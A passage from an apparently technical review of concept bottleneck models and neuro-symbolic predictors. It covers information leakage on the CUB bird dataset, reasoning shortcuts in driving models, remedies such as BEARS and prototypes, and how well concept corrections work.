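Soft models had almost the same concept accuracy as hard models, but their species accuracy reached 71 to 75 per cent, close to the 77 per cent of an ordinary classifier. About 60 points of that accuracy must come from leakage. Concept accuracy can't distinguish a soft model that leaks heavily from a hard model that barely works.

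### How much do CUB's attributes reveal about the species?

Saralajew and colleagues estimated how much of a model's accuracy on CUB its concepts can explain by training classifiers on the true attribute labels, without images. They used the workers' original answers for the usual 112 attributes. The best of three types of classifier, a small neural network, identified the species 37.5 per cent of the time. The attributes are therefore informative, since guessing would be right 0.5 per cent of the time. But widely used CBMs and CEMs are right more than 70 per cent of the time.

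They left out the class-level labels because each species has its own list of attributes, which makes the task trivial. Park and colleagues' CBM identified 99.8 per cent of the birds when given those labels. The same 112 attributes can give an accuracy of 37.5 per cent or nearly 100 per cent, depending on which labels are used.

Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5 per cent the centre of a "reference band" and warn against treating it as an upper limit. Only one worker labelled each photograph, and careless answers make the species harder to identify. The labels also omit gradations that a person could see, such as how dark a wing is. More careful labels might allow a much higher figure. But keeping only the answers that workers were most certain about lowered accuracy to about 25 per cent, because it discarded so many answers.

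The fairest comparison is with models trained on the same instance-level labels. Of these, a CBM reached 58.2 per cent and a CEM 67.5 per cent, both at least 20 points above the reference.

### Do the scores account for the model's answer?

To test whether a model's concept scores contain enough information to explain its accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a probe, a linear classifier that predicted the species from the scores alone. They define the bypass gap as the model's task accuracy minus the probe's. A large gap suggests that the model uses something other than its concept scores. They also fitted probes to hard versions of the scores.

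| Model | Concept labels | Own task accuracy | Probe, soft scores | Probe, hard scores | Bypass gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 |
| CBM | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 3.6 |
| CEM | Instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 15.3 |
| CBM | Instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | 1.0 |

The CEM has the larger gaps, as expected, because it passes a vector for each concept to the label predictor. Saralajew and colleagues fitted a probe to those vectors, and it reached 75.0 per cent accuracy with class-level labels and 68.6 per cent with instance-level labels, both close to the CEM's own accuracy. So the vectors contain the missing information, which a person who reads only the concept scores can't see.

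A CBM's label predictor receives only the concept scores, so its gap should be zero. The measured gap of 3.6 points probably reflects differences between the probe and the label predictor, which was trained together with the rest of the network. This gives a rough estimate of the method's error. The CEM's gap of 7.2 points is only twice as large, but its gap of 15.3 points with instance-level labels is hard to attribute to that error.

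Leakage can occur even when the bypass gap is small, because the scores themselves can carry the extra information. With instance-level labels, probes predict the species with 52.1 per cent accuracy from the CBM's hard (yes-or-no) scores, but with only 37.5 per cent accuracy from the human answers those scores are meant to reproduce. Joint training may have led the model to encode the species in its scores. The model's answers may also be more consistent than those of many different workers, which would make them more informative without any leakage. The probes can't distinguish between these two explanations.

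With class-level labels, rounding the scores to yes-or-no answers lowers accuracy by less than one point. If those answers identify the species, rounding can't remove information about it.

### Does the information come from the whole bird?

Saralajew and colleagues next varied how much of the image each concept score could depend on. They compared a ResNet50, which can use most or all of the picture, with BagNets, whose features each depend on a small square patch. The number in each BagNet's name is the patch width in pixels. Each patch in BagNet-33, the patch network described earlier, covers about 2 per cent of the picture. All the models below learned from class-level labels, and a probe measured how well their frozen concept scores predict the species.

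| Network | Features for each concept | Training | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 0.93 | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 0.83 | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 0.80 | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 0.74 | 16% |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 0.84 | 65% |
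| BagNet-33 | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 0.70 | 21% |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Joint | 70.6% | 0.72 | 55% |

In the first four rows, species accuracy falls from 72 to 16 per cent as the patches shrink. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50's scores comes from outside a local patch. This fits their finding that patch-based scores for other body parts often depend on the head.

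But smaller patches also make the concept predictions worse. With class-level labels, a model that gets more attributes wrong should identify fewer species, whether or not any information leaks. In Park and colleagues' experiments, models trained on noisy labels had concept accuracies of 89 and 92 per cent and task accuracies of 23 and 50 per cent, respectively. BagNet-33's task accuracy of 43 per cent would fit between those two.

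Two other rows give better evidence. The ResNet50 with shared features and the BagNet-33 with separate features have almost the same concept AUC, 0.84 and 0.83, so they rank photographs by attribute about equally well. But species accuracy is 65 per cent using the ResNet50's scores and only 43 per cent using the BagNet's, so the scores from the network with the wider view carry much more information about the species. This is not proof, because the two networks differ in other ways too, and Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the network may change more than the size of the patch.

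They also point out that BagNet-33's 43 per cent is close to the 37.5 per cent reference, but the network learned from class-level labels, while the reference uses the workers' answers. A BagNet-33 trained on the workers' answers reached only 25 per cent.

A standard CBM computes each concept score by multiplying the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector and a measure of how well the two vectors align. In the CBM that Saralajew and colleagues examined, the two lengths explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and photographs with long feature vectors tended to activate many concepts at once. Fixing both lengths lowered concept accuracy only from 82.8 to 81.6 per cent, but task accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 per cent. The lengths may carry information about the species, but fixing them also squeezes every score into a narrow range, which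 could make the label predictor harder to train, and the original model was already weak.

### What does joint training trade away?

The last row of the table is the clearest case of leakage. Adding the species error to BagNet-33's training raised the species accuracy of its scores from 43 to 55 per cent, even though concept accuracy fell from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent, below the accuracy of always guessing "absent". Worse concept predictions would normally contain less information about the species, so the species error must have changed what the scores represent.

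These scores did just as well when rounded to yes or no, at 55 per cent, so the model wasn't relying on small differences such as 0.7 against 0.9. Many of its yes-or-no answers were wrong, but the errors helped to identify the species.

Koh and colleagues found much less conflict between the two aims. Their joint CBM identified species more accurately than their sequential one, at 80.1 per cent against 75.7, and made slightly fewer concept errors. They concluded that there was no trade-off overall, but in the caption to their plot of the two errors they noted "some trade-off" on CUB, where models with a low enough λ identified species more accurately. The extreme case, an ordinary classifier that ignores the concepts, reached 82.5 per cent.

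The weight λ sets how heavily training penalises concept errors, but the trade-off between concept and species accuracy also depends on the labels and the network. With class-level labels, a network that can use the whole bird faces little trade-off, because recognising the species is also a good way to predict all 112 attributes. A network limited to small patches may be unable to predict both species and attributes well. This would explain why joint training lowered concept accuracy by about 20 points for BagNet-33 but not at all for Koh and colleagues' network, though the two experiments also differ in other settings and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

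### Is sequential training free of leakage?

In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat sequential training as a way to rule out leakage. Their model uses CUB's human-labelled attributes, unlike the label-free Matryoshka models mentioned earlier. It ranks the 112 attributes by how much each one reveals about the species, with a penalty for repeating what higher-ranked attributes reveal. Separate label predictors then use the first 8 attributes, the first 16 and so on, so a person with little time can check only the top of the list.

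Chen and colleagues trained a version of the model whose concept predictor never received the species error, to show that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on leakage. They call this a "zero-leakage protocol". This version identified 72.1 per cent of the birds from 16 concepts and 73.8 per cent from all 112.

The name is too strong, because the concept scores in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment leaked under sequential training. The ResNet50 in the October 2026 audit is an even closer comparison. It learned only from concept labels, yet its scores could still be used to predict species with 72 per cent accuracy, almost exactly what Chen and colleagues report.

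The two papers use different standards. Chen and colleagues ask whether the species error could have distorted the concepts, and blocking that error prevents this. Saralajew and colleagues ask whether the scores contain species information without visual evidence for the attribute they name. With class-level labels, this can happen without any distortion, because the labels mark a striped tail as present even when the tail is out of sight.

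The evidence favours Chen and colleagues on soft-score leakage of the kind in the finch example, at least with all 112 attributes. The audit's ResNet50 gave a species accuracy of 72.1 per cent with soft scores and 72.6 with hard ones, so the soft scores added nothing. In Koh and colleagues' tests, the sequential CBM, which can learn to exploit soft scores, identified 75.7 per cent of the birds, compared with 76.0 for the independent CBM, which doesn't learn to exploit them.

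The answer is less certain with 16 concepts. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the correct labels for those 16 attributes were enough to reach 88.7 per cent accuracy, so a model could reach 72.1 per cent without leakage. But soft scores can add more information when there are fewer concepts. Converting the 16 scores to yes or no and refitting the label predictor would show how much that extra information contributes.

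### The case for leakage

Everything so far treats leakage as a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some of it is necessary. The argument starts from the observation that most concept sets are incomplete, meaning that the image contains information about the final label that the concepts lack. In symbols,

I(Y; X | C) > 0

where I(Y; X | C) is the information that the image X adds about the label Y once the concepts C are known. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales is one example. People can't foresee every concept a task will need, and labelling each one is expensive. Having a language model propose the concepts doesn't solve the problem, because models built that way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary classifiers.

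If the concepts are incomplete, a model that uses only a pure version of them can't be as accurate as one that uses the whole image. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies as evidence that people don't want to give up much accuracy for interpretability. A practical model therefore needs some way to pass on the information missing from the concepts, which is by definition leakage.

The argument doesn't excuse every kind of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if one can split each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ that stands for the concept and a remainder Rᵢ, and two conditions hold. The first is sufficiency:

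I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The remainders together must contain nearly everything about the label that the concepts lack. The second is localisation:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here Ĉ₋ᵢ and C₋ᵢ are the representations and the true values of all the other concepts. The concept's own part must add about as much information as the true concept would, so that a person can change that part and leave the rest intact. The finch example fails this test because the same number encodes both the black wing and the species, so correcting it to 1 erases the difference between the finches.

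To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a further training penalty for errors in the final label when every predicted concept is replaced with its true value and the remainders are left unchanged. To keep this penalty low, the network has to put information that the true concepts lack into the remainders. Minimising the penalty provably maximises the information in the remainders, but the proof assumes that localisation already holds. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation follows because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and using the true values they are given is simpler than encoding the same concepts again elsewhere.

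The main experiment uses only 22 of the CUB bird dataset's concepts and compares an independent concept bottleneck model (CBM) with a hybrid CBM, which adds 500 unlabelled units to the 22 concept scores.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM with the new penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The hybrid gains almost 26 points of task accuracy with practically no loss in concept AUC. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in each model's label predictor for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two CBMs that differ only in their random starting point (4.5). Without the new penalty, they shared 2.0.

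These results show that leakage needn't damage the concept scores, but they are weaker evidence that the hybrid is as interpretable as the independent CBM. The named concepts may have the largest individual weights while 500 smaller influences together determine many of the answers. A person who looks only at the 22 concepts won't find the source of the extra 26 points. The concept AUC doesn't establish interpretability either, because the hybrid can keep its extra information in separate units.

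Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete, and that a partial explanation is still useful. The second point is reasonable, but the first is doubtful for a hard CBM without side channels. Such a model computes its answer from the named concepts alone, so a user can trace each answer, right or wrong, back to those concepts. Incomplete concepts make the model less accurate, but they don't hide how it reached its answer.

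Some critics also warn that leakage makes it easier for a model to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concern but sees it as a problem for neural networks in general. The paper concedes that some leaky models stop responding properly when people correct their concepts.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. Havasi and colleagues proposed a side channel as a remedy for leakage, while Espinosa Zarlenga counts a side channel as a form of leakage. Both would keep the missing information separate from the named concepts. They differ more on what a model should do by default. Havasi and colleagues want users to be able to switch the channel off when they need a full explanation, and Espinosa Zarlenga sees little reason to choose the less accurate model.

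The case for leakage is strongest on a dataset like PartImageNet, where the true concepts allow only 12 per cent accuracy. Whether it also applies to the usual CUB models depends on which labels are used. Espinosa Zarlenga describes the 112 class-level attributes as complete by construction, since each species has its own list, and had to remove 90 of them to create an incomplete test. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete because the attributes recorded for individual photographs identify so few species. They agree that leakage can be benign, but want to know where the extra accuracy comes from before anyone credits it to the concepts.

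## Why can a driving model choose the right action from the wrong concepts?

A neuro-symbolic predictor trained only on actions can mistake pedestrians for red lights, because the car has to stop for both. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of concept predictions that fits the training labels as well as any model could but doesn't match the true concepts.

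The first half of that definition separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. More training can improve a model that gets both its concepts and its actions wrong, but a model that has taken a shortcut already has the lowest possible training error, so correcting its concepts would not lower that error.

Shortcuts also differ from leakage. Leakage requires a label predictor that can learn to use extra information in the concept scores, which fixed rules can't do. In a shortcut, the concept predictor adapts to the rules, and the concepts can be wrong even when every score is exactly 0 or 1.

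### How many wrong maps give the right action?

Under the earlier rule, the car must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. There are four possible situations, and the table shows what two faulty models output in each.

| True situation | Right action | Model A reports | Model B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light only | Pedestrian only |
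| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only | Red light only |
| Both | Stop | Red light only | Both |

Both models always choose the right action. If the four situations are equally common, model A gets five of the eight concept labels right, a concept accuracy of 62.5 per cent, and model B gets four right, or 50 per cent.

A map lists what a model reports in each situation. The model could give any of four reports in each of the four situations, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. To keep every action right, it has to report "neither" as "neither", but it can report each of the three stopping situations as any of the three. That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts.

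Marconato and colleagues write the general count as a sum over all maps α:

Σ_α [1 if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, otherwise 0]

Here g is a true combination of concepts, α(g) is the combination the model reports, and β is the rule that turns concepts into an action. In words, the sum counts the maps that lead to the right action in every situation the training data contain. If the data contain every situation, and n_y combinations of concepts lead to action y, the sum becomes a product over the actions:

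∏_y n_y^(n_y)

In the example, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so the count is 1¹ × 3³ = 27. This assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the rule gives exactly one action for each combination.

Concept accuracy reveals model A's flaw only if pedestrians are common enough. Suppose 60 per cent of scenes contain neither concept, 35 per cent only a red light, 4 per cent only a pedestrian and 1 per cent both. Model A's concept accuracy rises to 95.5 per cent, although the model never predicts a pedestrian. Its F1 for "pedestrian" is 0 with either mix of scenes.

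### The ambulance

The shortcut becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts under a different rule. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the concepts from an ordinary car are reused in an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency. If its emergency rule is "go unless there is a pedestrian", the ambulance drives at every pedestrian because model A never reports one. This problem could not have been detected from the car's record of correct actions.

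Some shortcuts are less dangerous. A model that reports every reason to stop as "pedestrian only" would make the ambulance wait unnecessarily at red lights, but it would not hurt anyone in the road. The danger depends on which concepts the model confuses and how the next rule uses them, so the number of shortcuts is a poor measure of it.

Marconato and colleagues point out two other consequences in their 2026 introduction to the subject. The model's explanations become false, since it would attribute a stop to a red light that isn't there. Also, a formal verification tool might prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is on, but the proof is of little use if that output doesn't respond to pedestrians.

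### The rules for BDD-OIA

The real driving task has 21 concepts and four actions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* gives these rules for going forward and stopping:

- A green light, traffic to follow or a clear road means "move forward".
- A red light, a stop sign or an obstacle means "stop".
- "Stop" excludes "move forward".

"Road is clear" means there is no obstacle of any kind. A left turn needs at least one of the three concepts that allow it, such as a left-turn lane, and none of the three that rule it out, such as a solid line. Right turns work the same way.

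These rules allow a vast number of shortcuts. Seven combinations of the six left-turn concepts permit the turn and 57 forbid it, so 7⁷ × 57⁵⁷ maps give the correct decision for every left turn. Marconato and colleagues multiply this by the same number for right turns and by 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ for going forward and stopping, which gives about 10⁹⁰³. The calculation is idealised because it assumes that every combination the rules allow occurs in the data and that the human labels obey the rules, which some of them don't.

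### What happened on real driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, a probabilistic neuro-symbolic predictor of the kind described earlier. They trained it with and without BDD-OIA's concept labels. Some versions also had an entropy penalty, which pushes the network to use "present" and "absent" about equally often for each concept. The table shows F1 scores in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

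| Model | Concept labels in training | Actions, F1 | Concepts, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | No | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog, entropy penalty | No | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog | Yes | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog, entropy penalty | Yes | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts learned first, rules applied afterwards | Yes | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | Yes | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score by 21 points but lowered its action score by about three. Someone who chose a model by action score alone would pick one of the two with the lowest concept scores.

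Across training runs without concept labels, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for the action score and 6.2 for the concept score. Runs that were almost equally good at driving had learned quite different concepts, as one would expect if many maps fit the actions equally well.

A concept confusion matrix compares the true combinations of concepts (rows) with the predicted ones (columns), so all of a perfect model's predictions fall on the diagonal. For some actions, DeepProbLog without concept labels predicted the same combination whatever the true one was, as model A does with its three reasons to stop. With concept labels, most of the predictions moved towards the diagonal. The exception was turning left, where many images lacked the concept labels that would justify the turn, and every version of DeepProbLog learned to predict those concepts as absent.

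The concept scores in this table probably use a different average from the mF1 scores discussed earlier. CBM-AUC scores 62.1 here, but Sawada and Nakamura reported an mF1 of 0.342 for the same design. Averaging the F1 for "present" with the F1 for "absent" would explain the gap if CBM-AUC's F1 for "absent" were about 0.90. If the table does use that average, always answering "absent" would score about 47, based on the published label counts. DeepProbLog without concept labels would then predict concepts less well than that constant answer, and the version with the entropy penalty would do about as well as the constant answer.

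### Why doesn't more data solve the problem?

All 27 maps in the two-concept example remain correct however many images the model sees, because the training data already contain every situation.

Marconato and colleagues tested this on two small tasks whose training data covered every combination. The tasks were deciding whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd and adding two handwritten digits. They trained three kinds of predictor: DeepProbLog, the semantic loss (a training penalty for breaking the rules) and logic tensor networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. Training continued until each kind had produced 30 runs with nearly perfect answers. On the bits, all the runs relied on shortcuts. On the digits, 97 per cent of the runs did so for DeepProbLog, 83 per cent for the semantic loss and 100 per cent for logic tensor networks.

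More data helps when it adds a missing situation. If the training scenes never showed a red light and a pedestrian together, the model could report anything in that case, and 36 maps would fit instead of 27. The benchmark suite includes a program, countrss, that counts a narrower class of maps before anyone trains a model. For a rule that requires three concepts to be true at once, it finds 6 shortcuts when the data contain every combination. With a single training example, it finds 48 if that example satisfies the rule and 336 if it doesn't.

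### What does help?

The next table applies the main remedies to the red light and the pedestrian, using the counting rules from Marconato and colleagues.

| Remedy | Maps that still fit | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 26 |
| Concept labels for one of the three stopping situations | 9 | 8 |
| Concept labels for two of them | 3 | 2 |
| Concept labels for all three | 1 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | 6 | 5 |
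| Ambulance rule as a second task | 4 | 3 |
| Separate processing of each concept | 1 | 0 |

Concept labels are the most dependable remedy, because they tie each output directly to its name, but they are also expensive.

Reconstruction requires the network to redraw the image from its concepts and some extra numbers for style. Two different situations then can't have the same set of concept values, because the network couldn't redraw both correctly. This rules out model A but not model B, which confuses the red light with the pedestrian while keeping all four situations distinct. Redrawing a busy street is also much harder than redrawing a digit.

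Training on several tasks at once rules out maps that work for one rule but not another. If the model has to choose the right action for both the car and the ambulance in every situation, it has to report pedestrians correctly. The three remaining shortcuts affect only whether a red light accompanies the pedestrian, which changes neither action, so they are harmless until a third rule is added.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows how strong this effect can be. The training pairs were 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A model can read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, and still get all three sums right. The error shows up in multiplication, because 0 × 2 would come out as 1. All three kinds of predictor had a concept F1 of about 0 when trained on sums alone, 38 to 78 per cent when trained on products alone, and 98 to 100 per cent when trained on both.

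With separate processing, each concept score can depend only on its own concept, so the "red light" output can't respond to a pedestrian. In the example, this leaves only the correct map. Separate processing cut the share of runs with shortcuts to zero in the two experiments with complete data. But it's much harder to give a network a traffic light without the rest of the street than to give it one digit at a time, which is easy. The BDD-OIA network computed all 21 concepts from the same image features.

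Even processing each object separately fails if too many combinations are missing from the training data. In MNIST-EvenOdd, a task that pairs even digits only with even digits and odd only with odd, Marconato and colleagues count 49 mappings from digits to concepts that still fit the training labels. No single remedy worked for any of the three predictors. Combining reconstruction, an entropy penalty and concept labels for the digits 4 and 9 raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.1 to 96.2 per cent, but raised the semantic-loss predictor's F1 only to 47.2 per cent.

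### Concept collapse, and a shortcut it misses

The benchmark suite measures one common symptom of shortcuts, concept collapse, with this formula:

Collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the size of the confusion matrix, and p is the number of columns the model uses at least once. Model A uses two of the four possible reports, so its collapse is 0.5. A correct model has a collapse of 0.

Model B does too. It swaps the red light and the pedestrian when they appear separately, but it still uses all four reports. An ambulance using it would wait at a red light with an empty crossing and drive at a pedestrian who crossed on green. Five of the 26 shortcuts have zero collapse, the same five that reconstruction does not remove.

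Trained models can also have low collapse and bad concepts. On Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, logic tensor networks had a collapse of 0.00 and a concept F1 of 0.35. The formula counts a column as used after a single prediction, so a few stray predictions can keep collapse low even when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Collapse is useful for explaining a low concept score, but low collapse isn't a reason to trust the concepts.

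### A synthetic street with reliable labels

BDD-OIA has no ambulance scenes, and its labels are unreliable. The benchmark suite therefore includes SDD-OIA, a synthetic counterpart with the same concepts, actions and default rules. Its generator picks an action, then a set of concepts that leads to it, and renders a 3D traffic scene with those concepts. The labels are the concepts used to render the scene, so they don't depend on crowdworkers deciding which reason matters most.

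The suite tests five models on these scenes. Only the CBM received concept labels, which covered nine safety-critical concepts in about 700 examples. For the ordinary network and the one built on CLIP features, a probe extracts the concepts after training. The last column gives results when red lights no longer matter in an emergency.

| Model | Actions, F1 | Concepts, F1 | Collapse | Actions under ambulance rules, F1 |
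|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic tensor networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| CBM | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Network on CLIP features | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Both neuro-symbolic predictors chose actions well from poor concepts but did worse under the ambulance rules. DeepProbLog lost 18 points and logic tensor networks lost 10, although DeepProbLog had a slightly higher concept F1. That score is an average over all the concepts, so it can't show whether a model confuses the two that matter under the ambulance rules. The other three models have no written rules to replace, so their results in the last column are harder to interpret.

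### Can a model signal that its concepts are ambiguous?

A model that can't distinguish red lights from pedestrians could at least indicate uncertainty between the two. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* describes a way to train models to do this without concept labels.

A single DeepProbLog network can't easily represent uncertainty about which concept is present. Suppose it gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each in a scene where the car must stop. It treats the two as independent, so it gives "neither" a probability of 0.25 and "stop" only 0.75. Training penalises a "stop" probability below 1, and the network can raise it to 1 by becoming certain of either concept, whether or not that concept is in the scene.

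BEARS trains several networks, one after another, and averages their concept predictions. If one network is sure of a red light and another is sure of a pedestrian, both predict "stop" with certainty, while the average gives each concept 0.5. To encourage such disagreement, network number t maximises

L + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ p̄) + γ₂ · H(p_t)

L rewards correct actions. The KL term measures how far the network's concept predictions p_t are from p̄, the average prediction of all the networks so far, including this one. H is the network's uncertainty, and the weights γ₁ and γ₂ balance the terms. If the rules and data determine a concept, every network should predict it the same way, so the ensemble stays confident about it.

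On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog alone had a calibration error of 0.84 for its concepts. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, so the model was almost always sure of its concepts and mostly wrong. BEARS cut the error to 0.58 overall, and from 0.75 to 0.14 for the concepts behind going forward and stopping, grouped together.

Better calibration can show people which examples to label, though it doesn't make the concepts correct. On a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog started with labels for ten red squares and was then given labels for the shapes it was least certain about. With BEARS, its concept accuracy passed 90 per cent after 50 label requests. Without BEARS, it levelled off at about 75 per cent, no better than when the shapes to label were chosen at random. Training time for BEARS grows with the number of networks, and the experiments used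 five to ten.

### Learning from a few labelled images

*Right for the Right Reasons* tries to make better use of a small number of labels. The network turns each image into a vector and averages the vectors of a concept's labelled examples to get that concept's prototype. The closer a new image's vector is to a prototype, the higher the probability the network gives that concept. How training on the rules moves an unlabelled image's vector then depends on its distance to each prototype as well as on the action. A digit that resembles the labelled 4 is therefore less likely to be classified as a 6 just because that makes the sum correct.

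With one labelled image per digit, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 on MNIST-EvenOdd from 0.04 to 0.96. Pretraining an ordinary network on the same images, plus over 150 altered copies, raised it to 0.55. On Kand-Logic, prototypes reached 0.94 and pretraining reached 0.91, so most of the gain there came from the labels. Prototypes need labels for nearly every concept. The Kand-Logic score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled examples, and to 0.42 when two had none.

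The gain on real streets was much smaller. With all 21 concepts labelled on 126 BDD-OIA images, less than 1 per cent of the training set, concept F1 went from 0.08 to 0.16. Collapse fell further, from 0.82 to 0.35, so the model used many more combinations of concepts but most of its predictions were still wrong. The standard deviations of the two F1 scores were 0.13 and 0.15, larger than the gain. (The 0.08 isn't comparable with the 39.4 per cent from 2023, because the two experiments used different set-ups.)

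Rare concepts may be part of the difficulty. If the 126 images were a random sample, about one of them would contain "obstacle: person", based on the published counts. One image is enough to show what a handwritten 4 looks like, but not all the ways a person can block a road.

The 2026 introduction by Marconato and colleagues concludes that an effective remedy without a significant labelling cost remains an open problem.

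### Borrowing concepts from a vision-language model

Another approach is to use a model that learned its concepts elsewhere. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) prompts a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model to list the objects in a picture, then passes the list to a program that applies the rule exactly. The vision-language model is trained without the rule, so training can't distort its concepts to fit the rule, and any remaining errors are recognition errors.

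This method was compared with fine-tuning the same model to answer directly. One task was to decide whether a row of handwritten bits contains an odd number of 1s, and the model was fine-tuned only on rows of three bits.

| Method | Three digits | Five digits | Seven digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 99.8% | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| Concepts from the model, then the exact rule | 97.4% | 72.8% | 60.3% |
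| The same, after fine-tuning on concepts | 99.8% | 90.5% | 83.8% |

On longer rows, the directly fine-tuned model did no better than chance. The model fine-tuned on the concepts did much better, even though it too was trained only on rows of three.

In another task, the model still reached right answers from wrong concepts. It had to decide whether all objects of the same shape had the same colour. With seven objects, Chen and colleagues measured a concept accuracy of 62.4 per cent before fine-tuning, but the rule still gave the right answer 92.2 per cent of the time. Misreading one object often doesn't change whether the rule holds. As with reasoning shortcuts, this happens because many different lists of concepts lead to the same answer, but it isn't a reasoning shortcut itself, since no training on answers produced it.

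Digits and coloured shapes are far easier to recognise than a rider half hidden behind a van. In street scenes, the approach will work only as well as the vision-language model recognises the concepts, and checking that would still require concept labels.

### Shortcuts or poor labels?

DeepProbLog's concept F1 on BDD-OIA is 39.4 per cent, about 61 points short of perfect. Training on the concept labels raises it by 21 points, roughly a third of the shortfall. Shortcuts can't be the main reason for the rest, because training directly on the labels penalises a model for swapping one concept for another. Faulty labels, rare concepts and objects that are hard to see are more likely causes, but the scores don't show how much each contributes.

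The 21 points may overstate the effect of shortcuts. A model trained on the labels also learns the workers' habits, such as marking only the main reason for a stop. A model that had never seen the labels would lose points for not sharing those habits, even if its concepts were perfect.

Shortcuts are still part of the problem. Poor labels would lower the concept score in every run, but they don't easily explain why that score varied so much between runs with nearly identical action scores. SDD-OIA provides stronger evidence because its labels come from the generator. The two neuro-symbolic predictors chose actions well on it but scored only 0.46 and 0.49 on concepts.

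For left turns, the labels are the more likely cause, since even training on the labels didn't prevent the collapse. The mix-up in the names of the turning concepts, described earlier, could leave left turns without their reasons. But it should cause similar trouble for right turns, and Marconato and colleagues report the failure only for left turns.

A simple test, which needs no neural network, would be to apply the BDD-OIA rules to the human concept labels and count how often the resulting actions match the human action labels. If they often disagree, even a model with perfect concept predictions would get many actions wrong, and training on actions would push it away from the concept labels. If they nearly always agree, shortcuts would account for more of the 21 points.

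## Does higher concept accuracy make a model's concepts more usable?

If a model's concepts match their names, correcting a wrong one by hand should usually improve the final answer. The concept scores should also work with another model's label predictor and stay accurate when the background of the photograph changes. Researchers have tested all three on birds, so we can check whether concept accuracy predicts the results.

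### Correcting a bird's attributes

Koh and colleagues simulated a person who always knows the correct labels and corrects attributes in groups, so one answer about wing colour sets "black wing", "red wing" and every other wing colour at once. The simulated person corrects the groups in random order, using the class-level labels. If the photograph doesn't show a body part, all of that part's attributes are set to 0 instead.

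An independent model can take the corrected 0s and 1s directly. Sequential and joint models use logits, which have no natural maximum. Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present and to the 5th percentile if it is absent.

Corrections helped the independent model most, although the gain was large only after several groups were corrected. The sequential model gained less, and the joint model did not improve, even though it had the highest concept accuracy (96.9 per cent) and task accuracy before corrections. The percentile rule may be part of the reason. When Koh and colleagues fed probabilities instead of logits into the joint model's label predictor, corrections worked better, but task accuracy without corrections fell from 80.1 to 77.6 per cent.

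The independent and sequential models give the most informative comparison because their concept predictors learn in the same way and have the same concept accuracy, 96.6 per cent. The difference in gains from correction must therefore come from the label predictor. Only the independent model's label predictor learned from true concept labels, which corrections supply.

Koh and colleagues found the same thing on knee x-rays. Replacing a three-layer label predictor with a linear one made corrections less effective, although the concept predictions were identical. They concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy together are not enough to predict how well corrections will work.

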